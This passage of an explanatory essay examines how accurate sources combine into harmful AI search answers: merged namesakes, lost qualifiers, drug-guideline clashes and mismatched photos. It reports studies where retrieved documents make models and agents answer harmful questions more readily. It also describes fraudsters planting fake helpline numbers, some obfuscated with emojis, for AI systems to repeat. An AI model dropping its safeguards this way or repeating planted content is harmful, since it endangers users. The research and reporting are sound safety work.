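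The bold 1 equals 1 when $C$ supports the fact and 0 when it doesn't. The Dick Hanley paragraph scores 100%, because at least one of the two Hanleys' pages supports each fact. Like any rule that uses only verdicts on the parts, the score cannot distinguish a true biography from a mixture of two. Chiang and Lee show that a common method of scoring citations has the same problem, since a paragraph can be wrong even when every sentence cites a page that supports it.

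Their revised score, *D-FActScore*, first groups together the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks all the group's facts against that person's page only. If the groups are $F_1, \dots, F_N$ and the matching pages are $C_1, \dots, C_N$, the score is

$$\text{D-FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a \in F_i} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C_i].$$

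One of their examples is a paragraph about John Hemming, a British historian and explorer. It gives him a school and a physics degree that belong to two other John Hemmings. The paragraph scores 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore. A simplified list of seven facts shows where these numbers come from. Five are about the historian: his birth date, his profession, his work on the Incas, his birth in Vancouver and his upbringing in England. The other two are the school and the degree. Wikipedia supports all seven, so

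$$\text{FS} = \frac{7}{7} = 100\%.$$

But a reader would think that all seven were about one man. They therefore form a single group, which the historian's page supports only in part:

$$\text{D-FS} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 71\%.$$

If the paragraph had said clearly that the school and the degree belonged to two other men called John Hemming, the facts would have formed three groups, each with its own page, and the score would have been $(5 + 1 + 1)/7 = 100\%$. An answer can therefore cover several people without lowering its D-FActScore, as long as the reader can tell them apart.

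Chiang and Lee hired three annotators to score 300 biographies by hand, 100 from each of three models. The annotators also counted how many people a reader would think each text described, and how many it really described. The averages were:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the reader would see | People really described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023 version) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
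| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama beat Tulu when the annotators checked facts separately but lost when they checked them by person. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu copied less but was better at separating people with the same name. Llama's copying kept its individual facts well supported but was not enough to make its biographies accurate.

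A larger model didn't help much. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters got 86.4% and the one with 13 billion got 86.0% on an automatic version of the revised score, which tends to be higher than the score from human annotators. Adding examples with ambiguous names to the prompt didn't clearly help either.

The models tested all date from 2023 or earlier, and today's are far more capable, so the table doesn't show how often a current search assistant merges two people. The names were also chosen to be difficult. But the flaw in FActScore does not depend on the model, and a more capable one would still get a full score for any merged biography it produced.

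D-FActScore requires knowing which source pages belong to which person, which is easy on Wikipedia and hard elsewhere. It also covers only mixed identities. Chiang and Lee point out that true facts can combine badly in other ways. Their example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and no names are confused, but neither fact causes the other.

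*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) roughly indicates how often a model introduces errors when it joins claims into a text. Its pipeline split machine-written biographies into separate claims and merged them again with a small Llama model. Perfect splitting and merging would have produced entirely factual output, but the factuality scores were 94.4% and 92.7% for text from two different models. The researchers inspected 20 faulty outputs, traced five to statements that the merging step had invented, and concluded that such errors were relatively rare. The sample is tiny and the count covers only invented statements, so it provides little evidence about how often true statements are attributed to the wrong person.

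### What two audits of Google measured

A large audit of AI Overviews also checked facts one at a time. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected trending searches in 19 categories and ran each one in a fresh browser from a single location in the United States. Just over half of the searches were about sport. Their program saved every overview that appeared and the text of most of the cited pages. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a language model, extracted and checked the claims.

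It judged that the pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims and vaguely supported another 4.4%. The remaining 11.0% were the missing and contradicted claims, plus 1.4% on which the cited pages conflicted. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited an unread social media or video page were correct, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%.

This seems to be a fairly reliable measure of support for single claims. Two people relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts and, after settling their differences, agreed with 98. Claim extraction was weaker and missed about one fact in six in a sample of 100 overviews.

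But the audit was not designed to detect lost qualifiers or merged identities. The model compared each claim with all of the cited pages together, much as FActScore compares each fact with all of Wikipedia. An overview that merged the two Dick Hanleys and cited a page about each would probably pass. The model did replace pronouns with full names when it extracted the claims, which would help distinguish two people who shared only a surname.

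The audit can miss lost qualifiers because it checks whether the pages support what the overview includes, but not whether the overview left out something important. An overview could repeat an adult dose correctly, omit the warning about children, and have every claim marked as clearly supported. The program also converted the cited pages to plain text, which would have removed the strikethrough from the risotto mistakes in the checker's copy as well.

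Many unsupported claims are harmless. For example, one overview listed the ticketing site AXS as a place to buy Coachella festival tickets, though none of its sources mentioned AXS. The 11.0% figure therefore can't be an estimate of joint harm, or even an upper or lower limit on it. The same caution applies to health, where the cited pages supported 94.8% of claims, the highest share in any category. The sample also included only 74 health overviews.

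Hu and colleagues read the page more as a parent would. They picked out questions about baby care and pregnancy from a public dataset of 10.4 million Bing queries and sampled several kinds, such as "how to", "when" and yes-or-no questions. For some yes-or-no questions, they added versions asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe". On 8 and 9 April 2025, their program ran all the questions on Google from a New York address. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of them and a featured snippet for about a third. Both appeared on 322 pages, and human annotators compared the two answers on each.

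The answers were inconsistent on 32.3% of these pages. On 18.7% of pages, the largest group, they gave different numbers, such as times or measurements that didn't overlap. On only 1.8% did they directly contradict each other, with one answer amounting to yes and the other to no. The remaining 11.8% included pages where the answers gave different preconditions, such as an age limit, an allergy or the need for a doctor's approval. This group is the most relevant to lost qualifiers, but it also includes pages where one answer missed the point of the question or described a risk as more serious, so the share caused by a missing condition is unknown.

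Google highlights part of many answers, and some readers read only that part. When the annotators compared only the highlighted text, the inconsistency rate rose to 40.7%. The increase is consistent with highlighting removing context, since the highlight is taken from text that the system has already shortened. The boxes disagreed on seemingly minor subjects, including feta cheese and sleeping positions in pregnancy, where a reader who missed a qualifier could face serious consequences.

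None of these figures measures the rate of joint harm, and a reader who notices a conflict may ask a doctor. Conversely, the audit would count two boxes as consistent even if they agree because both have lost the same warning. For the low rate of medical safeguards, Hu and colleagues counted only suggestions to consult a health professional, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need one. An answer could include that suggestion and still omit the age limit that mattered.

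The audit also found 157 overviews in the results pages' code that were hidden from users. These were of lower quality than the visible ones. When a page also had a snippet, only 31% of the hidden overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Google evidently withholds some overviews after generating them, so at least one check probably runs on finished text. The trigger is unclear, but Hu and colleagues noticed that the hidden overviews often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material, so the filter may respond to the topic rather than to conflict with the rest of the page.

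## Sound sources that a model merges into harmful advice

A model can write harmful advice from sound sources even when it keeps every qualifier and doesn't confuse one person with another. It may put harmless facts to a harmful use, or combine two good instructions that are unsafe to follow together. AI researchers have measured this mostly with harmful questions. For innocent questions, the best data come from medicine and concern guidelines that experts wrote for one disease at a time.

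### Safe paragraphs, unsafe answers

Developers often expect a model to be safer when it answers from documents they trust. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested this in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, using eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions from existing test sets. Each model answered from its own knowledge and then again with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. BM25, a standard word-matching search method, picked the paragraphs from about 20.5 million. One version of the instructions told the model to use only the paragraphs, and another let it add its own knowledge. The two versions gave nearly the same results, so the figures below are for the stricter one.

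An and colleagues judged the answers with Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Its training data included few documents like the paragraphs, so they added a second judge, Llama-3-70B, for those. A paragraph counted as unsafe only if both models classified it as unsafe, and a set of five counted as unsafe if any of its paragraphs did. By this standard, 94.7% of the sets were safe.

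The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 rated unsafe:

| Model | No retrieval | With safe paragraphs | With unsafe paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
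| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The paper's best-known figure is that unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. This covers all the questions, including the few with unsafe paragraphs, and it follows from the table:

$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 7.5\% + 1.7\% = 9.2\%.$$

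About four-fifths of this model's unsafe answers came with paragraphs that had passed the check. The true share may be a little lower, because a paragraph failed only if two judges agreed to reject it, so some doubtful ones will have passed. An and colleagues reviewed a sample by hand and were satisfied with the method.

Retrieval didn't affect every model this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, and Zephyr was already so unsafe that the paragraphs made little difference. Gemma seemed to become safer, but apparently only because it was bad at finding answers in the paragraphs. On harmless questions whose answers were there, it got 42.5% right and declined to answer 22.2%, so it probably also failed to find material for harmful answers.

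Even a single retrieved paragraph changed how some models behaved, and unsafe answers generally became more common as the number of paragraphs grew. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 risk categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it.

### Facts put to a new use

After reading a sample of the unsafe answers that models had written from safe paragraphs, An and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the model puts harmless information to a new use. In their examples, a passage about how police track vehicles became advice on avoiding pursuit, and a passage on countering climate change denial became material for a speech promoting that denial. The other is that the model adds harmful material from its training, even when instructed to use only the paragraphs.

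The researchers suspect that safety training is partly responsible. It mostly teaches models to refuse direct harmful questions, and a request to summarise some documents looks like a different task. Once the model starts answering, it may draw on all its knowledge. The researchers did not test this explanation directly or report how often each kind of failure occurred.

The new uses are more relevant to joint harm because, in those cases, the facts in the answer come from sound sources and the harm comes from selecting and arranging them to suit the question. A dangerous detail that the model adds from memory is harmful on its own, whatever the documents contain.

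Even the new uses don't really fit the definition of joint harm, which concerns an ordinary reader who is misled or endangered by the answer. Someone who wants to escape the police and gets advice that works has not been misled. The finished text is also harmful by itself, so a filter that checks only the text could catch it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about joint harm to innocent users, but strong evidence that a company can't skip checking the answers just because it has checked its document collection.

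A safety filter that checks a model's answers can become less accurate when it is also given the documents the model read. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 2, on answers that models had written using retrieved documents. Each classifier judged the same answer twice, once with the question alone and once with the documents, which were harmless, added to the question. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average. In a sample of 150 changed verdicts, 64% had been correct without the documents.

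### Later tests and search agents

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tests which property of the retrieved documents makes answers unsafe. It gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a set of Wikipedia documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three automatic judges flagged it.

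All five models were least safe when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were only on topic, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Ministral-3 gave harmful answers about as often as they did without retrieval, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often, and only Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly more harmful. Random documents led to the safest answers, so longer prompts cannot fully explain the drop in safety.

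This result partly contradicts An and colleagues, who found a clear rise with safe paragraphs in most of their models. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain some of the gap. The difference in documents could also matter, because Indira Saravanan and Fraser deliberately left out the article with the answer, whereas a paragraph that passed the earlier check could still contain part of an answer.

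Qwen answered the harmful questions correctly 15.9% of the time without documents and 17.3% with on-topic ones. The documents apparently made Qwen more likely to write something harmful, but hardly better at answering the question.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models a harmful request with a real web page and scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Even pages that argued against the behaviour, for example with safety warnings, raised the average score of eight open models from 1.80 to 2.25. The harmful details were often absent from the page, which suggests that they came from the model's own knowledge. The effect disappeared when the pages were irrelevant to the request.

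But four of those eight models are from the Qwen family. Based on the scores for each model, the warning pages raised the Qwen average by about 0.7 points and the average of the other four by about 0.2. The two studies therefore agree better than their headline results suggest. Relevant but harmless documents seem to raise some models' scores a lot and others' only slightly. Scores also rose for all six closed models, but by less than a tenth of a point for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet.

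Search agents, which write their own queries and can search several times before answering, show a similar decline. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of one set of harmful prompts without retrieval and 55% with web search. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 89%. With a small Llama model, one retrieved document caused most of the decline, and more accurate retrieval did not fully restore safety.

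The decline can be avoided. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the models they were built on, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers. Adding rewards for safe answers and safe search queries cut harmful answers by more than 90% in a 7-billion-parameter model, which still answered ordinary questions about as well as an agent trained for accuracy alone.

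Most of the models in these studies are small, and all are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants. The studies also contain very little about innocent questions, although Yu and colleagues tested one small Llama model on 250 harmless prompts. It scored 4.39 out of 5 for safety without retrieval and 4.45 with web search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the test was not designed to bring together documents with conflicting advice.

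### Good advice for one illness at a time

An instruction can be safe for one task and dangerous for another. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found this in AI agents that save notes on past tasks and retrieve them later. Some notes were harmless in isolation but could be unsafe in a sensitive setting, for example when a step involves lighting something inside a home. People who follow instructions have the same problem, and the best measurements of it come from medicine.

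A clinical guideline tells doctors how to treat a condition, usually based on trials and expert agreement. Many patients have several conditions, so several guidelines apply to them. The studies below are about guidelines, not AI, but an assistant that retrieved the best page for each of a user's illnesses would be working with the same kind of material, and guidelines at least assume that a doctor will use judgment in applying them.

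In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) invented a 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They followed the American and international guidelines for all five conditions, and where the guidelines left a choice, they picked the simplest and cheapest treatment with the fewest side effects. Even so, she would have to take 12 medicines in 19 doses a day, at five different times, and keep up 14 other activities such as diet and exercise. The medicines cost $406 a month.

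Some of the recommendations conflicted. A drug for one of her illnesses could worsen another or interact with a second drug, and some drugs interacted with food. The guidelines would also contradict each other on exercise if she had nerve damage in her limbs from diabetes. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline warned that some patients with advanced nerve damage should avoid it.

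A reader who saw both passages could notice the contradiction and ask a doctor. A model that merged them into a weekly plan might hide the contradiction, because a plan has to either include the walk or leave it out. The merged answer would look better organised than the two guidelines but contain less of the information the patient needs.

The woman was hypothetical, so her case shows that such conflicts are possible but not how common they are. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, counted them more systematically. They took 12 guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and concentrated on three, for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure. A family doctor and two pharmacists looked up every recommended long-term drug in the *British National Formulary*, the standard British reference on medicines.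 They searched for clashes with the 11 other conditions and with drugs that any of the 12 guidelines recommended:

| Guideline | Drugs recommended | Clashes with another condition | Potentially serious clashes between drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 23 | 32 | 133 |
| Depression | 13 | 6 | 89 |
| Heart failure | 11 | 10 | 111 |

Nearly all the clashes with another condition involved chronic kidney disease, and many of these called for a different dose rather than a different drug. The clashes between drugs were more varied and included bleeding, dangerously low blood pressure and toxic levels of lithium. The guidelines rarely mentioned them. The diabetes guideline warned of two, the depression guideline warned only about bleeding when patients combine certain antidepressants with aspirin or similar painkillers, and the heart failure guideline discussed none of its 111 clashes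 between drugs.

These are counts of possible pairs, so they don't show how many patients were harmed. "Potentially serious" describes how bad the effect would be, not how likely it is. Most of the pairs involve at least one drug that the guidelines recommend only for some patients. The guidelines date from 2006 to 2011, so current ones may be better.

Suppose someone asks an assistant about treatments for heart failure and for another illness, and the assistant quotes both guidelines perfectly. If the recommended drugs interact, the answer is dangerous even though every part is accurate and complete. This is the strict case of joint harm. The seizure snippet left out a warning that was on the source page, but here the heart failure guideline never contained the warning, so extracting its text better would not help. An audit that compared each claim with its source would find both treatments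 fully supported.

Dumbreck and colleagues think too many warnings are missing for guideline writers to add them all, because the resulting guideline would be hard to use. They recommend that writers concentrate on the common and severe risks and that publishers develop interactive formats for the rest.

Fewer clinical guidelines cover patients who have several illnesses at once. *Canadian guidelines for clinical practice*, which examined 16 guidelines using Boyd's criteria, found that 15 gave specific advice for patients with one additional condition, but only three did for patients with two and only one for patients with more than two. This is understandable, since the number of possible combinations grows quickly with each added condition.

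### What happens when software checks the pairs

The obvious remedy is to check combinations, and hospitals have tried this for decades. Their prescribing software compares each new drug with the patient's other drugs and alerts the doctor if a pair is in its table of interactions. In this field, experts have already listed the dangerous combinations.

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. In a Saudi hospital in 2020, they overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* counted only the most severe class of alerts at a large teaching hospital, where doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 between 2019 and 2021. Across the studies in a systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden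 Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, override rates for interaction alerts ranged from 56.3% to 95.6%.

A doctor may override an alert after considering the danger. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reason was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by a plan to adjust the dose (27.1%). In both cases, the doctor had decided that the risk of the pair was manageable. In the teaching hospital, pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Doctors accepted about four-fifths of those recommendations, so the alerts occasionally led to a useful correction.

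Other overrides are mistakes. In the systematic review, assessors judged from 0% to 95% of interaction overrides to be appropriate, depending on the study. That range is too wide to estimate the figure for an average hospital, and the differences probably reflect which alerts each hospital had switched on as well as how careful its doctors were.

The teaching hospital's false alarms occurred mainly because the software treated drugs as overlapping for too long a period and ignored patient details such as heart-rhythm measurements. One combination of two types of blood thinner produced 49.8% of all alerts. The table may have correctly listed those drugs as dangerous together, but the software lacked enough information to determine whether a particular patient would take them together and what would happen if they did.

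A shopping or search assistant that used such a table would have even less information. It would have only the current question and perhaps some earlier ones, without prescription dates or test results. No pharmacist would review the warnings that a user dismisses. If the assistant warned about every listed pair, users would probably learn to ignore the warnings, as many doctors have. It could ask which other medicines the user takes, information that hospital software usually has already, but this would delay every answer about a headache.

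*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* points out that tables also miss combinations nobody has entered. Language models can read free text and take account of a patient's circumstances, but their results so far are mixed. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, published in December 2025, models found an interaction in only 68% to 80% of cases with four to six drugs. They did worse as the number of drugs grew, and they missed 24% to 30% of the pairs in the most serious category, which patients should avoid altogether.

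*ChatGPT's Attitude, Knowledge, and Clinical Application in Geriatrics Practice and Education* describes one invented case of an 85-year-old woman. ChatGPT found five drug interactions but missed another, along with three drug-disease interactions, and it warned about lung disease that she didn't have. A 2026 review, *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, concludes that language models do well on common interactions but fail on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training.

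Newer models may well score higher, but all these tests gave the model a list of drugs or a patient's case and asked about the medicines. Someone who asks what helps a sore knee is not asking for an interaction check, and a model that would pass these tests might still not run one.

### Recipes

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot, a meal planner that used a language model to write recipes from whatever ingredients a customer typed in. Customers soon began to enter things that were not food. Given one list of household cleaning products, the planner wrote a recipe for a drink that it described as refreshing but that would have given off chlorine gas. Other customers got recipes for sandwiches containing glue or ant poison. The company said it was disappointed that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately, and that it would keep improving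 its controls.

The drink is better evidence of a missing basic filter than of harm from combining sound parts. The gas forms only when the products mix, but nobody should drink either product alone, so checking whether each ingredient was edible would have stopped the recipe. The same check would have caught the glue and the ant poison. The planner also retrieved nothing, since customers supplied the ingredients, and many of those customers were plainly trying to make it fail.

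Suppose a user asks an assistant how to make garlic oil as a present. The assistant finds a good recipe for fresh garlic in olive oil, with instructions to keep it in the fridge and use it within a few days. It also finds a good article on oils flavoured with dried herbs, which can be kept for months in a cool cupboard. The longer storage time suits a present better, so the assistant combines the recipe's ingredients with the article's storage advice. Fresh garlic in oil at room temperature can grow the bacteria that cause botulism, and the person who receives the bottle may not see, smell or taste anything wrong.

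Every ingredient is edible, and both pages are correct about their own oils. A table of dangerous pairs would not help much either, because garlic and oil are safe together in thousands of dishes and become dangerous only when fresh garlic sits in oil for several days outside the fridge. Checking the finished recipe could catch the problem, provided the checker knew about botulism and noticed that the storage advice came from a recipe without fresh garlic.

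## Pictures, links and adverts placed beside text

A picture, phone number or advert usually reaches the screen unchanged, and readers infer from its position what it relates to. They assume that a photograph above a name shows that person and that a number under a company's name belongs to the company, even if no sentence in the answer states this. When a language model merges two recipes, by contrast, the error is in the wording of the answer.

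The components that choose these parts mostly rely on clues that take little computation and are usually right. A picture component looks for matching names or words around the picture. A phone number tends to come from a page that also mentions the company. Links are chosen by topic, shops suggest products that earlier customers bought together, and an auction decides which adverts appear. All of these clues differ from the connection the reader assumes, and the difference is easiest to see with pictures.

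### The engineer and the serial killer

In June 2021 Hristo Georgiev, a software engineer in Switzerland, discovered that a Google search for his name returned his photograph with a Wikipedia entry about a serial killer. He first suspected a prank, but then saw that the Wikipedia article contained no photo of him. The Next Web's *A Google algorithm misidentified a software engineer as a serial killer* (2021) reports his explanation that Google's software matched the picture to the entry because he and the killer had the same name.

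The box he saw was a *knowledge panel*, which Google describes as an automatic summary of a person, place or thing, with a short description, pictures and key facts drawn from hundreds of sources. Here the text came from Wikipedia and the picture from somewhere else. Each was acceptable alone, since the article described a real murderer and the photograph showed a real engineer, but together they gave anyone who looked Georgiev up the impression that he had killed people. This makes the incident an unusually clear real example of joint harm.

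A name is an especially weak clue when the subject of the text has few photographs online. Suppose $m$ people share a name, and the web holds $n_i$ usable photographs of person $i$. A component that knows only the name and picks one of these photographs at random will show person $j$ with probability

$$\frac{n_j}{n_1 + \dots + n_m}.$$

Suppose a component picks at random from the pictures that match a name. If the text is about a long-dead murderer with one photograph online, and a living namesake has nine, the picture will show the wrong person nine times in ten. If the murderer has no photograph online, the picture will always be wrong. Real components use more than the name, but a system that always shows a picture does worst when no correct one exists, and would do better to show none in that case.

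Other panels have shown the wrong Malcolm Glenn, and CNN's Melissa Bell in place of Vox's Melissa Bell, according to the Information Professionals Association's *The Google Feature Magnifying Disinformation*. Matching professions as well as names might have distinguished an engineer from a murderer, but would hardly help with two women who both work in news.

Searches for ordinary phrases can also place a picture beside the wrong text. In 2019 a search for "self-hating Jew", an antisemitic insult, produced a panel with a photograph of the comedian Sarah Silverman above the phrase. A Google spokesperson quoted in The Atlantic's *Google's Knowledge Panels Are Magnifying Disinformation* explained that a news article had included both the picture and the phrase. The article probably reported that a politician had used the insult against Silverman. If so, the panel showed the insult with her picture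 but left out who had said it. A component that only detects that a picture and a phrase appear together can't distinguish a description of the person pictured from an accusation made against them.

Google removed Georgiev's photograph from the panel after he reported it, and he credited users of Hacker News, an online forum, with speeding up the response. Anyone can request a correction through a feedback link, and the subject of a panel can also verify their identity with Google and suggest changes, including a preferred photo. The second option would not have helped Georgiev, because the panel was about the killer. Someone in his position has to notice the panel and then use the feedback link or go to court, as the plaintiff did in the Australian case *Trkulja v. Google*.

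### A headline that became a caption

In June 2020 MSN, Microsoft's news site, illustrated a story about the singer Jade Thirlwall's reflections on racism with a picture of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, another mixed-race member of her band, Little Mix. Thirlwall criticised MSN on Instagram and said people confused the two of them all the time. She seems to have assumed that a person had chosen the picture, but sources at the company said Microsoft's AI software had selected it, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft's robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers*. Microsoft had recently decided to replace the site's human editors with that software.

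Microsoft blamed the mistake on a feature it was testing, according to its explanation quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft shows AI journalism at its worst with Little Mix debacle*. MSN normally used the first photograph from the original article, but the feature put a different picture from the same page next to the headline. This made it look "as though the headline was a caption for the picture". If this is right, the software never tried to identify anyone, even though the mistake looks like a failure of face recognition. The newspaper asked Microsoft why it was using software that could not tell mixed-race people apart.

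According to Microsoft, each part was acceptable on its own. The headline was accurate, and the photograph of Pinnock was a genuine picture from an article about her bandmate. The software changed only which picture appeared next to the headline.

A check could have compared the photograph's original caption with the name in the headline. That would work well for a story about one singer, but less well for news in general. Editors often illustrate a story about a minister with a picture of a building or a crowd, and a strict rule about names would reject many good choices.

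Microsoft said that it replaced the picture as soon as it became aware of the problem. The same software also picked stories for the site, so staff had to delete reports about the incident that the software had selected as likely to interest MSN's readers. According to The Irish Times, managers also warned the remaining editors that the software might override their decisions and try to republish a deleted story.

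### Mushroom pictures that were wrong at the source

In the constructed example about field mushrooms, the photograph was correctly labelled at its source but appeared on screen without the label. In a real case from 2024, the source itself was partly wrong. MycoMutant, a moderator of the Reddit forum r/mycology, searched Google for *Coprinus comatus*, the shaggy ink cap. The first image in the box above the results was AI-generated and looked nothing like the species. 404 Media's *Google Serving AI-Generated Images of Mushrooms Could Have 'Devastating Consequences'* traces it to Freepik, a stock image site. Freepik's page disclosed in the description and in a label on the image that AI had made the picture, but it wrongly gave the species as *Coprinus comatus*.

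Google's box therefore repeated the false label and left out the true one. This technically fits the definition of joint harm, because a nameless picture of a mushroom doesn't misidentify anything until it appears beside the name of a species. But the false match already existed on Freepik, so the case is more like the advice to put glue on pizza than Georgiev's photograph. A fairly simple filter could have prevented it by keeping AI-generated pictures out of searches for wild species, using only the query and the label on the source page.

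The evidence shows that the picture was a bad match, but it doesn't show that anyone was poisoned. The shaggy ink cap is edible, so a person who trusted the picture would look for a mushroom that doesn't exist and might pick the closest match.

By the time Xataka On's *Google's AI Is Confusing Up Mushroom Species in Response to User Searches* covered the story, the picture no longer appeared in Google's results in Europe. But MycoMutant had noticed the same problem with other species, and worried that a picture gains credibility when Google displays it, which leads other automated systems to copy it. Removing the picture from Google's results would not remove those copies.

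### Real photographs with another event's caption

Researchers call a genuine photograph with a caption from a different event an *out-of-context image*. In 2021 Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach built *NewsCLIPpings*, a large collection of such images for training and testing software that detects the mismatch. They took real news photographs with their captions and had a program find a different real photograph for each caption, without editing either. Some replacements fitted the words of the caption, some showed the same person on another occasion, and some showed a similar scene. One of the program's main tools was CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture fits a text. A search engine that used the same kind of score to choose illustrations could make the same mismatches by accident.

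A high score offers little protection because similar events look alike. A photograph of a politician's rally in March almost perfectly fits a caption about their rally in May. Given only the picture and the caption, the best detector in the original study was right about 60% of the time on a test where guessing would get 50%.

Later systems did much better by looking outside the pair. Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2022) had their software search the web for other copies of the photograph and for pictures that went with similar captions, then compare what it found. If another site dates the photograph to March, the caption about May is probably wrong. This method was about 85% accurate on the same data. By 2024 Papadopoulos and colleagues had reached about 93%, in *Similarity over Factuality*, but they were sceptical about what such scores mean. They found that a simple measure of how closely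 the picture and caption resembled the search results could compete with much more elaborate systems, so a detector can apparently do well on this test without examining whether the caption is true.

Even a detector with 93% accuracy would cause trouble in a search engine. Half of the pairs in the test are mismatched, whereas most pictures in real answers are presumably right. Suppose that 1 in 100 is wrong and that the detector errs on 7% of both good and bad pairs. Among 10,000 illustrated answers, it would catch 93 of the 100 bad pictures but also flag 693 good ones. A company might accept that many false alarms if each one only removed a picture, since most answers can do without one, but probably not if each one blocked the whole answer.

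A search engine can also check a photograph more easily than a fact-checker who finds a suspicious picture on social media, because it took the photograph from a known page and can look up the original caption there. If Georgiev's photograph came from a page about a living engineer, comparing that page with the Wikipedia entry would have exposed the mismatch without further search.

### Wrong phone numbers

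People can see that a mushroom looks odd, but they can't tell a fraudster's phone number from any other by looking at it, and the person who answers may sound professional. Fraudsters plant some of the wrong numbers that appear in AI answers, but others have more innocent causes and need different remedies.

Alex Rivlin needed a shuttle to a cruise ship and called a number that, he said, Google's AI Overview had highlighted as Royal Caribbean's. The person who answered knew what the shuttles in Venice cost and where they picked up passengers, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. When two bogus charges appeared the next day, he cancelled his card and got the charges reversed. According to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), fraudsters usually get such a number into an answer by posting it as a company's helpline on review sites, message boards and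 other pages. If enough pages repeat it, a search system may treat it as fact.

A newer method exploits the reputation of other organisations. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes criminals who break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and publish PDF files there without the administrators noticing. The files contain false customer service numbers and are written to attract Google's crawlers.

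One of the travellers in that report, Marcia Hannon, was rearranging flights for a group of six in their 70s and 80s. She called a number that Google displayed for Swiss International Air Lines and signed a form that she thought would pay for new tickets. An unrelated merchant then tried to charge her $4,500, and American Express flagged the payment before it went through.

Planted numbers like these are harmful parts rather than joint harm, but the search system gives them a much larger audience.

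Rivlin and Hannon also both had trouble finding a working number. He couldn't find one in the cruise company's app. The number on her tickets was disconnected, and the airline's chat window showed 47 people ahead of her. A planted number is more likely to appear when the real one is hard to find, much as a namesake's photograph is when the web has no picture of the right person. Google's reply to the newspaper is consistent with this. Its spokesman said that AI Overviews direct people to official information for common searches, and that the company was working on "rarer queries like these".

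Three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, built a system to detect fraud campaigns that post false phone numbers for AI systems to repeat. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that they found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. The attackers put emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers to get past filters, but AI systems can still read them. Deleting the posts doesn't always help, because archived copies can still supply the false number. The count of targeted brands doesn't show how often AI assistants gave customers a false number.

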